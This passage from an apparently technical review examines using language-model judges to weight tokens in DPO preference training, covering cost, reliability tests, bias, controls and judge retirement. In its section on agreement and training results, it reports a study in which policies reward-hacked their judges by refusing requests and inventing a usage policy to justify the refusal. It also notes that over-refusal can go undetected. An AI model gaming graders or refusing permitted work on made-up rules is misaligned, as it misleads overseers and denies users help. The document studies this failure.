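Attacks succeeded two to three times as often with reused data, which is a large loss in relative terms, though Hu and colleagues call it slight. The two Llama models still got about four fifths of the improvement, and Mistral-7B got about three fifths. Utility was one to two points higher on all three models, although the Llama-3.1-8B figure is one of those the paper repeats for another run.

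On Llama-3.2-3B, the learning rate may explain the whole difference. At the lower rate used for the other models, training on the model's own data gave the 1.85 percent mentioned earlier, the same as training on reused data. Hu and colleagues do not say which rate they used in the reuse test. If it was the lower one, reusing data did not worsen this model's result.

The other two models normally train at the lower rate, so their losses are probably real. Mistral-7B lost most in other languages, where successful attacks rose from 37 to 126, and under persuasion, where they rose from 11 to 66. This is probably because Llama-2-7B's responses contain its own mistakes, and Mistral-7B makes different ones. The judge's scores still describe the text accurately, but they may concern errors that the new model was unlikely to make.

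Reused data should also be compared with data that needs no new annotation. Plain DPO on the existing BeaverTails pairs left fewer successful attacks than AW-DPO with reused data on the two Llama models, but more on Mistral-7B. The difference in earlier safety training makes this comparison less clear too, but the results suggest trying existing pairs before paying for new ones.

Annotations are easier to reuse with a fixed public dataset because every model trains on the same responses. For example, He and colleagues trained four models on one annotated dataset. At the example's prices, splitting the cost of nine calls per pair across four models would reduce it from 1,376 dollars to 344 dollars per model. For token weights, the trainer should store the judge's scores by character position so that they can be matched to the tokens of each policy's tokenizer.

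### Ways to spend less

He and colleagues take the median of three scores, which always lies between the first two, whatever the third is. A program can therefore skip the third call when the first two scores are close enough. This saves up to a third of the calls, which would lower the cost from $1,376 to as little as $917.

One way to reduce the cost is to use a smaller judge. Salinas and colleagues measured how often Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes agreed with people about which of two responses was better. Ties counted as a separate outcome, so agreement by chance would be below 50 percent.

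| Judge's parameters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 3 billion | 42% |
| 7 billion | 45% |
| 32 billion | 48% |
| 72 billion | 50% |

The 32-billion-parameter judge used less than half the compute of the largest one and scored only two points lower. Judges with fewer than 7 billion parameters did no better than a rule that always picks the longer response. These figures are for judging whole responses, and finding the faulty words may be harder.

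**Judge designs can be tested on small samples.** Salinas and colleagues searched 4,480 combinations of model, prompt and settings for about $2,000. They estimate that the usual method, which ranks many language models with every judge, would have cost about $2 million. They tried every combination on a ninth of the test comparisons, the best third of the combinations on a third of the comparisons, and the best ninth on all of them. The three stages cost the same amount each, and together cost a third as much as testing every combination in full. Most of the thousandfold saving must therefore come from other changes, chiefly checking judges directly against human preferences, which requires far fewer judgments. For token weights, the equivalent would be checking against a small set of responses in which people have marked the errors.

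Annotation can cost less if a cheap judge scores every pair first and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive judge. If the cheap judge costs a tenth as much per pair and passes on 30 percent of the pairs, the total is 0.1 + 0.3, or 40 percent of the cost of using the expensive judge for every pair. In the worked budget, that is 61 dollars instead of 153. If the cheap judge costs half as much and passes on 60 percent, the total is 110 percent, so the screening costs more than it saves.

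The program also needs a way to identify doubtful pairs. He and colleagues recommend recording how much a judge's scores vary between rubrics, and the program could send pairs with a large variation to the expensive judge. This requires at least two calls to the cheap judge per pair. It also fails to catch errors that the cheap judge misses every time, so the expensive judge should also check a random sample of the remaining pairs.

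The trainer can reduce the cost of annotation by sending the judge only the pairs that the starting model ranks with little confidence, such as those to which it gives similar probabilities per token for both responses. Scoring a quarter of the dataset costs a quarter as much, and the remaining pairs keep a weight of 1 on every token, as in DPO. However, the pairs that the model ranks confidently may include the errors that most need correction. A fair test would compare the selected pairs with an equal number chosen at random.

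Zhang and colleagues trained a small scorer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on their judge's preferences in about 20 hours. Its preferences matched the judge's on 88.6 percent of new pairs. They then used it to select answers and to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. Text2Grad's scorer similarly supplies rewards for phrases.

DPO doesn't need a scorer, but using one can still save money if the judge labels part of the dataset and the scorer labels the rest. With nine calls per pair, judging 10,000 of the 60,000 pairs would cost 229 dollars instead of 1,376, plus the cost of training and running the scorer. With one call per pair, the scorer would save at most 127 dollars, which hardly justifies a second model and the errors it adds.

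## Testing whether the judge's weights can be trusted

A judge's weights can be bad in three ways. The judge may score the same response differently each time. It may give consistent scores that people who read the response would reject. Or it may give scores that people accept, but that produce no better model than training without them. A judge can pass a test for one fault and still have the others, so a trainer needs to test for all three.

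| Question | Test | Sample | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the judge repeat itself? | Score the same responses three times, then again with a reworded rubric | 200 responses | Kappa over tokens |
| Does it agree with people about which parts matter? | Compare its marks with those of two people, and have it look for planted errors | 200 responses for the marks, 200 with a planted error, 200 without | Kappa, share of weight on the marked tokens, rates of hits and false alarms |
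| Do its weights improve the trained model? | Train with the judge's weights and with controls | Five runs per setting | Difference in test scores, with a margin of error |

The sample sizes are practical minimums. With 200 responses, the margin of error for a rate near 50 percent is about 7 percentage points either way, and with 400 it is about 5.

### A statistic for marked spans

Percent agreement is misleading for spans because most tokens have no mark. Two judges that each marked a random 5 percent of the tokens would agree on 90.5 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

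$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tokens on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks a token. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance and can be used with graded severities or more than two judges.

Suppose one judge marks "74" in the rejected pencil response and another marks all five tokens of "7 × 12 = 74". They agree on 16 of the 20 tokens, or 80 percent. Expected agreement by chance is 0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75, or 72.5 percent, so kappa is only 0.27, although both judges found the same error. The trainer should therefore also report how often two judges' spans overlap at all.

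A more direct measure is the share of a response's weight that falls on the tokens people marked. If a person marks only "74", the raw weights from the earlier formula give a share of 34 percent with the first judge's marks and 15 percent with the second's. Under DPO, the share is 5 percent.

To compute kappa for a whole sample, the trainer should first pool the tokens of all responses. The trainer should then estimate the margin of error by resampling whole responses, because tokens in the same response are not independent.

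### Does the judge repeat itself?

The simplest check is to send the judge the same request three times and compare the weights. This check is easy to pass because most interfaces let the user turn down the model's randomness. The trainer should therefore also reword the rubric and, if the judge sees both responses, swap their order.

One result from research on faster text generation suggests that labels for single tokens can be very unstable. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model checks them all at once. Some versions accept a token the larger model would not have chosen if the difference is harmless. To learn which differences are harmless, a method called AutoJudge swaps a token, lets the model finish its answer, and labels the token critical if the final answer changes. *JuDi* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined these labels over four trials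 and found that only 25.4 percent of tokens consistently kept the critical label.

This result is only indirect evidence about external judges. AutoJudge labels tokens by regenerating the rest of the answer, and a token that changes the outcome in one continuation may not change it in the next. An external judge reads a finished response, where an error such as 7 × 12 = 74 is wrong every time it is read. The figure also requires agreement in all four trials, which is a strict standard. A token with a 71 percent chance of getting the label in each trial would get it in all four only 25.4 percent of the time. Still, the result is a reason to ask a judge which words are wrong rather than which matter most, because importance depends partly on what the model would have written next.

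For external judges, the best public evidence on consistency comes from He and colleagues, although they score pairs and not tokens. Their judges were three commercial models: Qwen-Max from Alibaba, GPT-5-mini from OpenAI and Gemini-2.0-Flash from Google. Each judge scored every pair once under each of three rubrics. One rubric was cautious about wrong labels, one asked how much a model could learn from the pair, and one asked for a direct comparison. The paper gives no overall figure for agreement but prints all nine scores for six example pairs. The score is the size of the difference times the judge's confidence in it:

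| Example pair | Lowest of nine scores | Highest of nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: where to find a vulture to ride | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Factuality: acidity and pH | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Instructions: classify an Indian dish | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Reasoning: does one sentence follow from another? | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Helpfulness: show a picture of a dog | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Style: rewrite a sentence | 0.05 | 0.24 |

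The judges agreed on which differences were serious and which were trivial. They disagreed most about the reasoning pair, whose temperature could be 0.12 or 0.22 depending on the judge and the rubric. He et al. picked the examples to illustrate the method, so the table does not show how often the judges disagreed across all 59,960 pairs. It also does not show whether any judge would repeat its score, because nobody asked a judge the same question twice.

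### Does the judge agree with people?

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, on 400 pairs of reasoning traces. Three human experts and three other models independently labelled each pair as a win, loss or tie.

| Who checked the labels | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.3% |

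With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so agreement with people was high and close to agreement with other models. It was also far above the 50 percent that Salinas and colleagues measured for a 72-billion-parameter judge, but the two tests differ in difficulty because Salinas and colleagues counted ties as a separate outcome, while Zhang and colleagues left out every pair that the checker called a tie. If people had called a fifth of the pairs ties, agreement on 90 percent of the rest would be agreement on 72 percent of all pairs.

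The 400 pairs were also easier than average. Zhang and colleagues kept a label only if DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same verdict with the two responses in either order and over repeated comparisons. About 130,000 comparisons produced some 104,500 pairs, so roughly a fifth dropped out, most of them presumably ties or inconsistent verdicts. A trainer who wants to rely on this result has to apply the same filter.

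The check covers only whole pairs, and a judge can pick the better response without knowing which words make it better. Checking token weights would require comparing the spans the judge marks with those people mark, and people are an unreliable standard for this. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, annotators who marked whatever they liked or disliked hardly agreed on exact spans. Annotators should agree more on a narrower task, such as marking the first factual error. Two people should mark every response in the sample, because the judge's agreement with a person is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. A kappa of 0.4 between the judge and a person would be poor if two people reached 0.8, but good if they reached 0.45.

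Having people approve the judge's marks is faster but is a weaker test. The reviewers who accepted 82 percent of Text2Grad's annotations saw the marked phrases first. People shown a reasonable mark may accept it without noticing a worse error elsewhere.

Planted errors avoid the problem of disagreement. The trainer takes 200 correct responses, changes one fact or number in each, and mixes them with 200 unchanged ones. The hit rate is the share of planted errors that the judge marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unchanged responses in which it marks anything. Planted errors are usually more clear-cut than models' own mistakes, so the hit rate on those mistakes is probably no higher.

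### Order, length and style

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that in early studies, language models used as judges agreed closely with people but favored answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own answers. Position bias is the easiest of these to deal with, because the judge can score one response per call or compare the two in both orders.

Length bias can be large. AlpacaEval reports a plain win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. In He and colleagues' results, Gemma-3-4B had a plain win rate of 55.0 percent before any preference training, but a length-controlled rate of 39.0 percent. For Qwen3-4B, length control also changes the ranking. Training with random temperatures gave a higher plain win rate than the best DPO run (19.3 versus 18.9 percent), but a lower length-controlled one (6.0 versus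 7.5 percent).

These figures are for GPT-4 Turbo as a grader, but a model that weights the data could have the same bias. In their rubrics, He and colleagues instruct the judges to ignore length and penalize padding, but they do not test whether the judges follow those instructions. A trainer can test this by adding a sentence that repeats an earlier one, or by rewording a sentence in a plainer style, and checking whether the scores of the other sentences in the response change.

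### Preference for related models

The evidence on whether judges favour their own family of models is mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how a judge ranks its own answer to a medical question with how a panel of other judges ranks the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, and judges favoured other models from their family by about as much. Removing the rubric did not eliminate the effect, and revealing which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8 percent, so hiding the names offers little protection.

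*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studies judges that also read images. Nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, nine or more would show this preference about 7 percent of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence.

Two other studies found no clear bias in judges toward their own model family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used human scores to remove real differences in quality, then subtracted the average preference of judges from other families. The remaining bias was at most 0.035 standard deviations for any of three families, well within chance. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong tendency for judges to pass their own family's answers more often. The tasks and judges differ, so these results do not refute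 the studies that found a bias, but they show that a trainer cannot assume the bias is present or absent without testing for it.

*Who Judges Matters* points out that such a test has to allow for quality, because a judge that scores its own family's text higher may be right. The comparison with a panel of outside judges is a reasonable solution for token scores too. For each response, the test would compare the severities one judge assigns with the average of the others and check whether the gap depends on who wrote the response.

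A judge's preference for responses from its own model family should do less harm in token weighting than in labelling. A lenient judge that misses most errors in such a response gives nearly all its tokens equal weight, so training on that response is close to ordinary DPO. In labelling, the same leniency could change which response wins. AW-DPO uses GPT-4o for both tasks, but both responses in each pair come from the same policy, so a general preference for that policy's style would mostly cancel out.

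### Plausible but wrong blame

A judge can also correctly identify a bad response but mark the wrong part. Suppose the pencil response continued, "With three more boxes, there are 74 + 36 = 110." The final number is wrong, but the second sum is correct given the first. If the judge marks only "110", training pushes hardest against a correct step.

People who label errors can make a similar mistake. Sun and colleagues criticize an annotation scheme in which every token after the first error counts as critical. In their example, an answer wrongly names Portugal and later Poland, and the annotators marked everything from "Portugal" onwards, although the only errors are the two country names.

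He and colleagues' reasoning example appears to contain a worse mistake, which they do not mention. The task asks whether "award_winner is starting organization" follows from "award_winner is beginning organization". The natural answer is yes, but both responses answer no. The chosen response also discusses a sentence about a journalist that is not in the task. Yet in all nine calls, the judge reported a confidence of 0.7 or 0.9 that the difference was real and that the chosen response was better. The rejected response discusses the right sentences, so a careful reader might well prefer it.

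The prompt labelled one response the winner, which may have biased the judges, though one example cannot prove it. It does show that three judges from three companies can agree on a doubtful verdict, and that taking a median or an average would not have corrected it. A trainer can test for this bias by swapping the winner and loser labels on a sample. A careful judge should then report low confidence.

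### Do the weights improve the model?

He and colleagues' study is the closest to a controlled test of a judge's scores, although the scores set the temperature of a whole pair. All training runs made one pass over the same data with the same optimizer. The researchers compared the judge's temperatures with the best of three uniform ones (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5) and, for three of the four models, with temperatures drawn at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

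| Model | Before training | Random temperatures | Best uniform temperature | Three judges, three rubrics | Best judge setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81% | 6.02% | 7.45% | 6.82% | 7.55% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96% | 39.35% | 41.08% | 41.02% | 42.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68% | not run | 32.57% | not run | 31.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65% | 32.02% | 34.80% | 34.19% | 34.19% |

The best judge setting beat the best uniform temperature on two of the four models. The gain on Qwen3-4B is 0.10 points, equivalent to less than one of the test's 805 prompts, and the gain on Gemma-3-4B is equivalent to about nine. The runs with the judges' temperatures used batches twice as large as the DPO runs and so made half as many updates, which may explain the gain on Gemma-3-4B. The comparison also favours the judges because their best setting was chosen from between 9 and 16 runs, depending on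 the model, while the best uniform temperature was chosen from only three.

Averages are fairer because they do not reward a larger number of tries:

| Model | Average of three uniform temperatures | Average of nine settings with one judge and one rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.8% | 41.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 32.6% |

The judges' small advantage on the first two models remains, but their disadvantage on the other two grows. On Llama-3.1-8B, all nine settings scored below the worst uniform temperature. On Mistral-7B, with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the judge, the score was 31.2 percent under one rubric and 21.0 percent under another. Either the wording of a rubric can lower the score by about 10 points or the lower-scoring run failed for some other reason. It is impossible to tell which, because each setting was run only once.

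Combining all nine judge scores beat random temperatures by 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B, 1.7 on Gemma-3-4B and 2.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 27 settings with one judge and one rubric on these models, 22 beat the random run, four did worse and one tied. These results suggest that the scores carry information about the pairs. But all nine settings for each model are compared with the same random run, so an unlucky random run could account for nine wins at once.

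The random temperatures also differ from the judges' in their average and spread. Shuffling each judge's temperatures among the pairs would have kept the average and spread the same and changed only which pair got which temperature.

The results suggest that uneven temperatures lower scores and that a judge's information roughly offsets the loss. Random temperatures scored below the best uniform one on all three models, as random token weights did in Dutulescu and colleagues' test. The judges recovered most of the loss without a clear gain beyond it. He and colleagues present using a judge as a way to avoid searching for the best $\beta$, which is a more modest claim than producing better models and fits the evidence better. Their study cannot show whether a judge does more good by pointing to the right tokens.

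### Agreement does not predict training results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, gives a strong reason to test judges with training runs rather than simply choose the one that agrees best with people or with a stronger model.

The researchers treated scores from gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, as the ground truth. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate those scores. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others gave a score immediately. After training, both kinds agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree on 738 test examples, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

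The researchers then used the judges in reinforcement learning. Judges that did not reason led to reward hacking, in which their scores kept rising during training while gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same policy began to fall. With reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores became very high, which looked like success.

The policy had learned to get undeserved high scores from the standard too. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and then declared its own refusal appropriate. The prompt for gpt-oss-120b included a rule against manipulative answers, but the trick still worked. It also worked on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge. There, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

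Offline weights are safer against this kind of exploitation. The policy needed many attempts and fresh scores to discover the trick, and with offline annotation the judge does not score new text during training. The judge's mistakes can still enter the weights, but the policy cannot find them by trial and error.

This protection weakens if the trainer repeats the cycle by sampling responses from the improved policy, having the judge score them and training again. Each round gives the policy some feedback on which responses the judge scores highly. AW-DPO completes only one round, so the risk is small.

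Two of the study's lessons apply unchanged to offline weights. First, two judges with nearly the same agreement score can lead to very different policies, so the training test is necessary. Second, even a strong language model can be a poor grader of the finished policy, which matters particularly for safety training. AW-DPO's rubric gives every clear refusal the best possible score, and its utility test, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither would reveal a model that had started to refuse harmless requests.

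### When one family weights and grades

As with 2D-DPO, a higher grade is hard to interpret when related models do the weighting and the grading. For example, a judge biased toward closing summaries gives them high weights in the chosen responses, which trains the policy to add them. A related grader then gives higher grades for the summaries, whether or not the answers have improved.

He and colleagues kept their judges and their grader separate in the sense that no model did both jobs. But GPT-5-mini and the grader, GPT-4 Turbo, both come from OpenAI. Their full results allow a rough check of whether this mattered. Averaged over the three rubrics, the win rates for each judge are:

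| Model trained | Qwen-Max | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.5% | 40.4% | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.4% | 29.0% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 32.5% | 32.8% |

If GPT-4 Turbo favoured models trained with an OpenAI judge's scores, GPT-5-mini's column should tend to be highest. It is highest only for Qwen3-4B. A small effect could go undetected among differences of this size, but there is no sign of a large one. Temperatures for whole pairs also give a judge's preferences in wording little influence on the trained model, and token weights would give them more.

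GPT-4 supplied the scores behind the preference labels in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that He and colleagues used, so plain DPO on this dataset already trains towards an OpenAI model's preferences. This affects the uniform baseline as much as the weighted runs, so it largely cancels when they are compared with each other, but not when either is compared with the untrained model.

Besides a grader from another developer, a trainer should use some tests that need no language model to grade. For example, IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words. He et al. prepared IFEval and two other benchmarks but published only the AlpacaEval results. For qualities that a program cannot check, people should compare at least a sample of the answers.

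### The minimum controls

No published study covered so far runs all of the following controls for an external judge's token weights.

| Control | How to run it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | Set every weight to 1 and search for the best $\beta$ as thoroughly as in the weighted runs | The gain comes from the data or from better tuning |
| Random weights | Draw weights from the judge's range and normalize them in the same way | Any uneven weights would help |
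| Shuffled weights | Move the judge's weights to other tokens in the same response | The spread of the weights matters, but not their position |
| A second judge | Use the same rubric with a model from another developer | The result depends on one model's habits |
| Several seeds | Repeat every setting with a different random seed | The difference is luck |
| An independent grader | Use a model from a family that supplied neither the labels nor the weights | The grader and the judge share preferences |

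The shuffled control should move marked spans as blocks, because scattering the heavy tokens one by one would also change how the weights are grouped. In a method with only two segments, such as AW-DPO, the trainer can instead shuffle the weights among preference pairs, keeping each pair's two weights together. This preserves the typical balance between reasoning and answer, but the weights no longer correspond to the pair they were assigned to.

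The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. If scores from different seeds have a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five takes about five runs per setting. Detecting a 1-point difference equally often takes about 17. Most of the gains in He and colleagues' study are smaller than 1 point.

Five seeds for each of five settings (the judge's weights, uniform, random and shuffled weights, and a second judge) make 25 runs. At 7 GPU hours for one pass over the data, as in the earlier estimate, they would take about 175 GPU hours. This total does not include grading, the second judge or the search for the uniform baseline's $\beta$.

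A trainer who cannot run all of these tests should keep the tuned uniform weights and the shuffled weights, with several seeds for each. The first comparison shows whether the annotation was worth its cost, and the second shows whether the judge weighted the right tokens.

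## Depending on a commercial judge

Someone who wants to check a result from judge-weighted training may want to repeat any of three things:

| What to repeat | What it requires | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | The preference pairs, the stored weights and the training code | Whether the published data produce the published model |
| The annotation | The same judge, rubric and settings | Whether the judge really gives these scores |
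| The finding | A different judge and new training runs | Whether the benefit depends on one judge |

He and colleagues call their stored temperatures an "auditable" artifact and promise to release them with the code and annotations. Anyone could then train on the same 59,960 pairs without calling a judge, although different hardware or seeds may change the result slightly. But He and colleagues told the judges to return scores without reasons, so a reader who doubts a score has only the number and the pair, and would have to query the judge again to learn more.

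Extending a dataset also requires the judge. In AW-DPO, each new policy generates its own responses, and GPT-4o has to score them. If GPT-4o is no longer available, a comparison between an old policy and a new one will mix the effect of the policy with that of the replacement judge.

Researchers can try to repeat the finding with a different judge. If weights from two unrelated judges both beat uniform weights, losing access to one of them matters little. But if the second judge's weights do no better than uniform weights, researchers need the first judge to find out whether it was more accurate or the original result was luck.

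### Model names that point to new versions

A company can change which model a name refers to. Google Cloud's *model versions* describes auto-updated aliases, which always point to the latest stable model. In its release notes for the Gemini models, Google (2026) reports switching the name "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026, and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. A trainer who used that name from the start of the year until June would have received scores from at least three models.

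A model name with a version number is safer, but the model behind it can change too. On October 8, 2026, Google announced that it was routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing 3.7 as a stable model. Requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash went to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

A date in a model's name does not guarantee that the name will keep referring to the same version. In May 2025, the forum thread *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* quoted Google's announcement that the March 25 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "now points to" the May 6 version. In another post, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer complained that Google had redirected the dated name without warning. The person who started the first thread thought the redirect had begun and then stopped, because responses on May 7 still carried the March identifier. An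 annotation job run that week could have mixed scores from both versions.

A redirect is harder to notice than a shutdown because the program keeps running. When Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a model as retired, requests to it fail with an error, which stops the job. The trainer can catch a redirect by saving the model identifier returned with every response, and by scoring the same 200 responses at the start and end of the job. If the two sets of scores differ by more than repeated scoring normally does, the judge has probably changed, even if the identifier hasn't.

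### Retired versions

Several of the judges described so far have already gone or have a shutdown date:

| Work | Judge | Retirement or scheduled shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' minimal edits | Claude-2 | July 21, 2025 |
| SP²DPO | Gemini-2.0-Flash | June 1, 2026 |
| SP²DPO | GPT-5-mini | December 11, 2026 |
| 2D-DPO, AW-DPO and Text2Grad | GPT-4o (versions of August and November 2024) | January 14, 2027 |
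| SaLT-DPO | GPT-4o-mini | January 14, 2027 |

These dates come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. The SP²DPO preprint is dated February 2, 2026. Google announced 16 days later that it would shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, and did so in June, so within four months nobody could repeat all nine calls per pair through Google's interface. Gemini 2.0 Flash had been available for almost 16 months. The September 29, 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months.

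Providers often give too little notice of a model's retirement for a new study. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialized variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Notice for preview models can be even shorter. Google announced the end of Gemini 3 Pro Preview on February 26, 2026, and shut it down 11 days later.

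Anthropic acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the parameters of its models and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. Researchers may be able to keep access for longer through Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which set their own retirement dates for some of Anthropic's models. OpenAI says it may be able to sell dedicated capacity to some developers after a shutdown.

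A trainer who receives a retirement notice should score a sample with both the old judge and its replacement while both are still available. Comparing the results shows how the judges' scores differ and whether the trainer can combine new annotations with the old ones or must rescore the whole dataset.

The rubric can disappear if the trainer keeps it only on the company's servers. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move the text into their own code.

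### Access limited to existing users

A provider can keep a model in service but close it to people who want to check a result. In June 2026, Google listed October 16 as the earliest shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On September 18, it said the 2.5 models would stay available until further notice, but only to users who had actively used them before. An independent researcher who had not used them could therefore not repeat the annotation of a dataset made with one of these models, even though the trainer who made it still could.

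Fine-tuned judges have a similar problem. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organizations new to it on May 7, 2026, and planned to stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Someone who used that service to train a judge to mark errors could publish the training examples, but others could no longer use them to reproduce the judge. The fine-tuned judge also becomes unavailable when OpenAI retires its base model.

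### Different answers at temperature zero

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) showed why answers often vary even at that setting.

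Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first and then 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A common explanation is that the parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines found that this is not what happens when a language model generates text, because repeating exactly the same batch of requests gives exactly the same result. The cause is that the batch changes:

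1. The server processes requests from many users together, and their number depends on how busy it is.
2. For speed, the software divides the additions differently for batches of different sizes.
3. The different order of addition slightly changes the probabilities of the next token.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the other one may win, and all the text after it can differ.

Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

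A judge that returns only a few numbers has fewer chances to diverge than one that first writes a critique. But changing even one token can matter if that token is the score. If "74" in the pencil example gets a severity of 1 instead of 2, its share of the response's total weight falls from 34 to 22 percent under the formula given earlier.

People who run the model themselves can fix the problem with software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. If the same ratio held for the 70-billion-parameter judge in the worked budget, 24 GPU hours would become about 39. The method still requires the same hardware and software versions, since a different processor can round differently.

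Customers of a commercial judge cannot install this fix, and on some interfaces they can no longer set the temperature. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, where a request that copies temperature zero from an older paper returns an error. Variation between identical requests is usually less serious than a change of model, because a trainer can measure it by repeating requests and reduce it by taking the median.

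### Terms, refusals and private data

Companies that sell access to language models have commonly forbidden customers to use the outputs to develop competing models. Whether this covers token weights depends on the wording. The judge generates the scores as text, so they are plausibly outputs, and a clause against any use of outputs in developing a competitor would probably apply. A clause against copying a model's behaviour may not apply, because the policy does not learn to imitate the scores, which only change how strongly it learns from text written by another model. The case is clearer when the judge rewrites responses, as in FIGA, because the policy then trains on text the judge wrote.

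A general assistant is more likely to count as "competing" than a small model that extracts dates from invoices. Other researchers' published work with a commercial judge is not evidence that they had permission. Before paying for annotation, a trainer should check the current terms, keep a dated copy, and ask the company in writing about anything unclear. If the terms do not allow publication of the scores, the dataset may be usable only in private.

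Refusals are a particular problem for safety training because a judge is most likely to refuse the text that most needs a score. The company's filter may block the request, or the judge may answer with a refusal instead of a number, so the missing scores are not a random sample. SP²DPO lost only 1.7 percent of its pairs to missing answers, but if 5 percent of all pairs had concerned safety and every lost pair had been one of them, it would have lost more than a third of its safety pairs.

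On AW-DPO's scale, 0 means completely safe. If the judge refuses to score a text and the program that reads the scores fills in 0, it labels text that the judge found too harmful to discuss as harmless, and could make it the chosen response. The program should instead record the refusal and send the text to another judge. An open-weight judge may refuse too, but the trainer can test several in advance and run them without an outside filter.

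Private data, such as medical notes or customer conversations, may come with a promise that nobody outside the organization will see it, and sending it to a commercial judge could break that promise. Removing names helps, but other details can still identify a person. The trainer needs to know how long the judge's provider keeps requests, who can read them and whether it trains on them. Running an open-weight judge on the organization's own computers avoids the transfer, but it doesn't make the judge's output safe to publish, because a judge that quotes errors copies some of the private text.

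### An open-weight judge for mathematics

Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (CU-DPO), used a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the judge. Its parameters take up about 15 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The model scored whole solutions to mathematical problems rather than individual tokens, so CU-DPO is evidence about using an open-weight judge but not about token weighting.

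The researchers took 450 problems and had a model solve each one with eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step. The judge rated the 3,600 solutions for correctness, efficiency and coherence, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. In the first stage of training, the policy learned from pairs that compared the best strategy for a problem with each of the other seven. In the second, it learned from pairs of better and worse solutions that used the same strategy. Most of these pairs consisted of an original solution and a corrected version. The loss printed in the paper is ordinary DPO, so the scores determine which solutions are paired and which one is preferred, but do not weight the loss.

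Mohsin and colleagues checked the judge's scores against independent evidence. The scores had a correlation of 0.867 with correctness on two sets of problems with known answers, and 0.821 with experts' ratings on proofs. The overall correlation was 0.850. Squaring 0.867 gives 0.75, so correctness accounts for about three quarters of the variation in scores on the first two sets. The rest could be noise, or it could reflect the finer differences in quality that are the reason for using a judge instead of an answer key.

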